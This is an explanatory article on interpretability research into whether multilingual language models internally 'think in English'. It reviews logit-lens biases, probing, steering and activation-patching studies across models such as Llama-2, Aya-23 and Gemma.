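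A shared feature also can't be used to tell which language a state is in. If the rows for "London" and 伦敦 both contain a feature, a state that pointed along the row for "London" would score highly on it, and so would a state that represented the city in no particular language.

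## How the biases bear on the claim that models think in English

Most of the evidence that multilingual models "think in English" comes from the logit lens, so any bias of the lens is a possible objection to the claim. Research on the question began with Llama-2, which was trained on two trillion tokens. About 90 percent of them were English and only 0.13 percent were Chinese, though that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

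### English in the middle layers of Llama-2

Wendler and colleagues tested Llama-2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers on translating a word, repeating a word and filling in a blank. In the last task, the model might have to fill in 花 ("flower") in a Chinese sentence about something that is often given as a gift and can be found in gardens.

On translation and fill-in-the-blank questions, all three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply and then declined, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly. The Chinese word overtook the English one late, and its probability jumped in the last five layers. The pattern was the same for German, French and Russian, and for Mistral-7B, a model from another company. In Estonian,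 the smallest Llama-2 often failed to translate the word, but the English word still appeared in its middle layers.

It would be natural to conclude that the model translates the prompt into English, works out the answer, and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, because of a measurement they call token energy. It compares the direction of a state $h$ with the directions of all the output rows $u_t$:

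$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(h, u_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(u_s, u_t) \text{ over all pairs } s, t}.$$

A typical output row has a value of about 1 on this scale. In the 80-layer model, states stayed around 0.2 until layer 70 and then rose to 0.3, just as Chinese took over from English. So while English led, most of the state pointed in directions that contribute little to any token's score. Cosines don't depend on length, so long rows can't have distorted this result.

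"Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that the middle layers work in a "concept space". When a prompt asks for the Chinese word for "flower", a state in these layers holds the idea of a flower together with other information, such as the requested language. The lens shows the English word because the unembedding rows for English tokens lie closer to the concepts than the Chinese rows do, as a result of how much English the model saw in training. The last layers then turn the concept into a Chinese word. On this account, the concepts lean towards English, but the model never produces an English word as an intermediate step.

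### Other training data, other languages

Models trained on a different mix of languages give different results, as would be expected if English leads because of the training data. LLM-jp-3, whose training text was 46 percent English and 49 percent Japanese, mostly favoured Japanese in the fill-in-the-blank tests by Zhong and colleagues.

Zhong and colleagues varied both the source and the target language in their translation tests. In Japanese-specialised models, Japanese appeared earlier in the network when the source was Chinese than when it was French. It also grew stronger in the later layers when the target was Chinese. They conclude that these models first use whichever of their main languages is closer to the source, then whichever is closer to the target. LLM-jp-3 tended to use one language at a time, while Swallow, which started as Llama-2, mixed English and Japanese.

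Teacher forcing may explain part of the link between Chinese and Japanese. Zhong and colleagues chose word pairs that are written differently in the two languages, but one of their examples is "music", which is 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese. If the tokeniser splits these words, both begin with the token 音, so a model that is about to write the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese one. The words then differ only in the second character, which is scored after the first has been supplied.

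They also asked 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 showed English in its middle layers and gave 英語 (the English language) as its final answer. The two Japanese-specialised models answered correctly. Llama-2's mistake is visible without the lens, but it concerns which country the model assumed, and a model could make the same mistake while processing everything in Japanese.

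*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared Aya-23-8B, trained on a balanced mixture of 23 languages, with Llama-3.1-8B and a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese. In translation from English to Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly Chinese in the adapted model and mostly English in Llama-3.1. In Aya-23 it showed several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, though English was still the strongest. Across 54 translation tasks, a language's total probability over the layers differed significantly between Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 for eight of the 13 languages tested.

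The Japanese signal in Aya-23 is less certain than the English one. The paper lists as a limitation that Japanese and Chinese tokens may overlap, so a state close to a Chinese answer could score as Japanese. The paper's formula also multiplies the state by $W_U$ without the final normalisation. If the code does the same, the readouts depend on the length of the state vectors, which usually grows with depth, and the lens's probabilities will be more concentrated in later layers for that reason alone.

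These studies all decide in advance which word the model should produce. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, let four models write freely and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent appeared in the readouts. Chinese shares no spellings with English, so its figures are the easiest to interpret:

| Model | Languages the model officially covers | Chinese words whose English equivalent appeared |
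|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order fits the training data, but the size of the gaps doesn't fit perfectly. French and German were major training languages for both Mixtral and Llama-3.1, yet Mixtral still showed more English for them. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may also matter. The count covers only English, so without a similar count of, say, German equivalents for Dutch words, it is hard to know how much of the pattern is specific to English.

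Nouns and verbs had English equivalents in the readouts much more often than articles and prepositions did, at least in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. This is some evidence against a simple frequency bias, because "the" and "of" are among the most common tokens in English text, and an output layer that merely favoured common English tokens should have produced them often. Part of the difference may come from how words were matched to English equivalents, since a word like the French "du" has no single equivalent.

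This variation doesn't prove that the states themselves differ, because training on more Japanese also changes a model's output rows and often its vocabulary.

### Three probes on the same states

Bayazit and colleagues studied this problem by applying different probes to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. The models ranged from GPT-2 to Apertus-8B, an openly documented multilingual model, and most had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

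For each state, a probe produces a distribution $q(\ell)$ over candidate languages. They compared three probes:

- The raw logit lens.
- A tuned lens, fitted on web text in 27 languages with an equal share for each.
- A Gaussian mixture model, which ignores the output layer altogether. It describes the typical states of each language by a bell-shaped cloud, and asks which cloud a new state most likely belongs to.

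To build the mixture, they ran at most 100 sentences per language through the model and collected the states at each layer. They reduced the states to the directions that carry 98 percent of the variance, and then computed a mean $\mu_\ell$ and a diagonal covariance $\Sigma_\ell$ for every language. All languages count as equally likely beforehand, so the probability of language $\ell$ is

$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)},$$

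where $\mathcal{N}$ is the density of the normal distribution. These probabilities are easily too confident. A diagonal covariance treats the directions as independent, so small advantages add up. With 200 directions and an average advantage of 0.05 nats in each, one language comes out about 22,000 times as likely as another.

When the right answer is known, the lenses can be scored on the tokens that could begin it in each language. For ordinary text there is no list of right answers, so Bayazit and colleagues used continuations:

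1. Take the middle of a prompt, and a window of five positions from there.
2. At a given layer, let the lens write a short continuation. One version always takes the top token. The other draws five samples from the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.9.
3. Give each continuation to GlotLID, a program that identifies the language of a text.
4. Keep only the candidate languages, rescale their scores to add up to 1, and average over the samples.

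The method needs no word lists, but it is less reliable in layers where the lens shows nonsense. Most tokens in a typical vocabulary are in Latin script, so nonsense will often be a string of Latin fragments. GlotLID must still assign it a language, which could plausibly be English. If the lens's tokens also go back into the model as input, one English token makes further English tokens more likely.

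Four measures summarise the results. Entropy, $-\sum_\ell q(\ell)\log q(\ell)$, shows how mixed the languages are. Dominance is the largest value of $q$. The pivot rate is the share of prompts on which the top language differs from the task's language. Agreement is the share on which two probes have the same top language. Suppose that for a Turkish prompt a probe gives English 0.40, Turkish 0.35 and French 0.25. Dominance is 0.40 and entropy is close to its maximum, but the prompt still counts as a pivot to English. Bayazit and colleagues avoided counting such near ties when they followed models through training by requiring a probability of at least 0.6.

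On translation prompts with known answers, the logit lens ranked the models in the expected order. Llama-2 gave English words a relatively high probability even when English was neither the source nor the target language. Aya-23 gave them a lower probability, and Apertus gave them the lowest.

The three probes gave different results on open text, which consisted of exam questions in ten languages other than English. In the second half of the layers, the raw lens gave far more probability to English than it had on the translation prompts, while the tuned lens and the Gaussian mixture both favoured the language of the question. The gap between the raw lens and the mixture was widest for models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods were applied to the same states, but only the raw lens results support the claim that the models think in English.

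The Gaussian mixture still showed some movement towards English. In Llama-2, some prompts moved to English and some to other languages. In Aya-23, moves to English rose markedly but temporarily. This rise is useful evidence because no property of the output rows could have caused it. In Apertus, nearly all moves went to languages other than English, and in OLMo-2, a mostly English model, the languages stayed clearly separate in almost every layer.

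The two probes also seldom agreed on the top language at any point in training. Bayazit and colleagues examined ten saved versions each of OLMo-2 and Apertus, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens. In OLMo-2, the mixture could separate languages from the first saved version, while the lens took the first 20 to 30 percent of training to settle. In Apertus, both changed abruptly between 20 and 40 percent. Instruction tuning made little difference to any of these results, even though it often uses less multilingual data.

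It would be wrong to count the result as two votes against one. Each probe leans in a direction that its construction explains:

| Probe | What it compares the state with | Language it is likely to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw logit lens | The output rows | Whichever language the rows favour, often English |
| Tuned lens | The output rows, after a map fitted to the final output | The language of the output |
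| Gaussian mixture | States from sentences in each language | The language of the text being read |

When an exam question is in Turkish, the expected output is too, so the last two probes would tend to agree even if the model reasoned in an English-like form. A state can keep clear traces of the Turkish text and still represent its meaning in a direction close to English words.

Bayazit and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Nobody can observe a latent language, so there is no ground truth to show which probe, if any, reflects the model's internal computation. They did no experiments that change the model's internal states, which is the obvious next step.

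### Steering with English vectors

Researchers can test a vector without the lens by adding it to a model's state and reading what the model then writes. Schut and colleagues used 72 target words, each with ten sentences and ten open-ended prompts in five languages. To steer a model towards "animal", they subtracted the states of contrasting sentences from those of sentences about animals, and added the difference while the model wrote. They also added a second vector to steer the output towards the desired language. They counted an attempt as successful if the text contained the target word and didn't collapse into stuttering.

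Topic vectors made from English sentences worked best overall, even better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that if the models' concepts were fully shared across languages, vectors from every language should work equally well. They acknowledge that earlier patching experiments by Dumas and colleagues suggested that concepts are shared.

The two results may be compatible. If every language uses the same direction for "animal", but the model processes English sentences more accurately than Dutch ones, ten English sentences would give a better estimate of that direction than ten Dutch ones. The English vector would therefore work better, even though the direction isn't specific to English. Making the Dutch vector from many more sentences would help to test this explanation, although more data can't correct a consistent error in how the model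 processes Dutch.

In another experiment, they mixed the states for the same question in two languages, such as "The capital of Canada is" in English and in Dutch. The models generally still gave the right answer and mainly its language changed, so the fact and the language seem to be partly separate. The models were most likely to answer in English. Like the steering result, this suggests a real tendency towards English that doesn't depend on the lens, but the tendency is in the output and gives little evidence about the form of the states in the middle layers.

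### A layer map from patching

Qian and Scherrer used activation patching to find when the choice of language and the content of a translation become available. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Gemma 3 4B, for example, might translate a Chinese sentence well into English but badly into Nynorsk, a written standard of Norwegian. Each prompt ends with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the state at that colon from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model generate text from there.

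A successful patch could have transferred the content, the choice of language, or both. They therefore compared four versions:

- the state from the same sentence
- the state from a different sentence
- the average state over all the good runs
- the average difference between good and bad runs, added to the existing state

If only the first version works, the patch carries content. If all four work, it carries something that the good runs have in common.

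Before layer 15 of Gemma, copying in a state from a run translating into English had almost no effect. From layer 15 to 16, all four versions of the patch took effect together. Similarity to the English reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 28.5 points over the unpatched output whether the state came from the right sentence or a random one. Depending on the language pair, 68 to 94 percent of outputs switched to English. At layer 17, it began to matter whether the state came from the right sentence. On a separate reading test with four possible answers, accuracy rose from 22 percent when patching at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17 if the state came from the same question, but stayed near chance if it came from another question.

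Switches to most other languages came later, mainly at layers 22 to 24, and they were weaker. At best, 12 percent of Nynorsk outputs became Swedish and 8 percent of Ukrainian outputs became Russian. The order was the same in two further models:

| Layer at which the patch takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English output | 16 of 34 | 18 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
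| A closely related target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

In Llama the change to English was gradual, building up over layers 10 to 13, so its stages are less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default English signal, but the patch alone doesn't quite establish this. The patched-in state came from a prompt that explicitly asked for English, so the experiment shows that a request for English can be transferred from layer 16 onwards, but not that the unpatched run favoured English at that layer. The model also did badly on the runs that received the patch, and a weak Nynorsk signal would be easy to override. A state from a prompt that named no target language would test for a default more directly.

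Still, the later layers could attend to the words "Norwegian Nynorsk" in the prompt, and they mostly corrected the patch when it was Swedish but mostly failed to when it was English. This difference suggests that English has a privileged place in these models, and the evidence does not depend on how the output layer treats middle-layer states.

The order of the stages is also weak evidence against a literal translation step. If the model first found the English sentence and then translated it, we would expect the English content and the push towards English to become transferable together. Instead, the push towards English becomes transferable one layer before the content. The gap is small, and the experiment covers only the last position of the prompt, so the content may already have been available at another position.

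When they searched for the source of the switch, what could be decoded from the model again differed from what affected its output. They used sparse autoencoders, trained here on the model's states instead of its output rows. At layers 15 and 16 of Gemma, adding one average vector switched the output to English, but no set of features they tried did so. At layer 24, the features separated Nynorsk from Swedish very clearly, but changing them hardly affected the output.

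### What a baseline changes

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to the same prompts and added up the probability of the tokens in each script. The timing mostly matches the patching results. In translation from English to Nynorsk, the Latin total is flat near 0.50 up to layer 15 and then climbs. In translation from English to Russian, the Cyrillic total stays at 0.05 to 0.10 through layer 23 and then climbs.

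Latin script therefore starts with a lead of 0.40 or more, long before any patch has an effect. Most of that lead probably reflects the number of Latin-script tokens in Gemma's vocabulary.

A simple correction treats the early level $p_0$ as zero and rescales the rest:

$$p' = \frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}.$$

With a baseline of 0.50 for Latin and 0.075 for Cyrillic, the figures become:

| Total | Layer | Raw | Corrected |
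|---|---|---|---|
| Latin, English to Nynorsk | 16 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| | 17 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| | 19 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cyrillic, English to Russian | 24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| | 33 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the layers at which the curves start to climb, so they still agree with the patching results. The early Latin lead disappears, as would any result that depends on a fixed threshold. For example, if a researcher took the first layer with a total of at least 0.5 as the point where the model chooses a script, they would place the choice of Latin near the start of the model using the raw figures, but at layer 17 using the corrected ones.

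The correction assumes that the early level contains no real preference, and even a corrected Latin total can't separate English from Nynorsk.

Qian and Scherrer added up the probability of English function words, such as articles and prepositions, at each layer. When the model was translating from English to Nynorsk, this total was 0.012 at layer 16, peaked at 0.47 at layer 22, and fell to 0.03 by layer 33. Token counts can't have produced this English phase, because the total started near zero and the vocabulary is the same at every layer. But some of the English may be left over from the source text. The same curve for translation from Chinese to Nynorsk would be better evidence that the model defaults to English.

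At layer 16, where patching already turns most outputs into English, the logit lens assigns about 1 percent of the probability to English function words. Both methods show a change at roughly the same layer, but the lens alone would not have shown how large the effect was.

### Latin letters without English

Some of what looks like English in the middle layers could be a preference for the Latin alphabet. Gurgurov and colleagues studied languages with two scripts, such as Hindi, which people write in Devanagari and, informally, in Latin letters. A model that switches from Devanagari to Latin letters is still writing Hindi.

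The logit lens may exaggerate how common the study's romanised fragments are, because a Latin fragment may be the only readable candidate where a tokeniser splits characters into bytes. The study's other evidence comes from changing the model's states.

They averaged the states of 900 sentences in each script and used the difference between the averages as a steering vector at every layer. Moderate steering could switch the script in both directions and largely kept the meaning. A vector built from Hindi and Arabic also turned most other non-Latin scripts they tried into Latin, including Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. The reverse vector pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic, so the direction seems to separate Latin from other scripts in general.

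They then looked for the attention heads responsible, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions. They copied the output of one head at a time between runs on the same sentence in two scripts, and measured how the balance between the scripts' tokens changed in the final output. Like the lens totals, this measure sums over all the tokens of each script, but a constant advantage from having more tokens cancels out because they measured the change in the balance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads in layers 20 to 30 strongly promoted Devanagari, and no comparable group promoted Latin.

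Replacing the output of the top five heads throughout generation turned Latin-script Hindi into Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. The opposite replacement turned Devanagari into Latin script on 77 percent of prompts. Replacing the output of five random heads never changed the script. Silencing the top ten heads instead turned 20 percent of Devanagari outputs into Latin script, but no Latin outputs into Devanagari.

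Gurgurov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model falls back on Latin script. The silencing result is the most direct support because it adds no Latin signal from another run, but the effect is modest, since 80 percent of the outputs stayed in Devanagari. All of this evidence concerns late layers and the script of the output. A fallback to Latin script would explain a Latin fragment such as "ka" shortly before a Devanagari answer, but not "flower", which is an English word and not a spelling of "fleur" or 花.

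### What each bias could do to the English signal

The biases of the lens differ in whether they could create an English lead, exaggerate a real one, or have no effect on it:

| Bias | Possible effect on the lead of English |
|---|---|
| Summed scores for words of several tokens | Exaggerate it where English words have fewer tokens |
| Scores divided by length | Shrink or reverse it where English words have fewer tokens |
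| First tokens that are single bytes | Create it, if the English word has a token of its own |
| Number of tokens per script | Create a Latin lead in script totals; no effect on a comparison of two single tokens |
| Row length and token frequency | Create it where two words are close, or exaggerate it |
| Format of the middle layers | Create, exaggerate or hide it |
| Text used to fit a lens | No effect on the logit lens; can hide or add English in fitted lenses |

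The Chinese tests by Wendler and colleagues avoid most of these biases because they compare single tokens and use a lens that needs no fitting. The biases from row length, token frequency and the format of the middle layers remain.

Row length could in principle decide between "flower" and 花. But English rows would have to be longer than Chinese ones quite consistently to affect an average over 139 words. The published figures don't show whether they are, because they give only the mean and spread for all rows together.

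Two other observations limit what the rows can explain. A long row can help one of two good candidates, but it can't explain why the right concept comes out of 32,000 tokens on prompt after prompt, so the state must contain something about flowers. The repetition task also serves as a control, though it wasn't designed as one. It uses the same Chinese words, and so the same rows, but Chinese rises together with English or even faster. If the rows alone put English ahead in translation, they should have done so in repetition too. They could still add to English's lead in translation, where the state gives Chinese less support.

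The format of the middle layers is harder to rule out as an explanation. If the output rows respond to the concept in a state but not to the request for Chinese, "flower" can rank first even though the state fully specifies a Chinese answer. Wendler and colleagues describe almost exactly this arrangement when they say that English words lead because their rows have a stronger concept component. On their account, the lead comes partly from the rows. Calling the concept "closer to English" describes how the state relates to the output layer, which the later layers don't use when they do the remaining computation.
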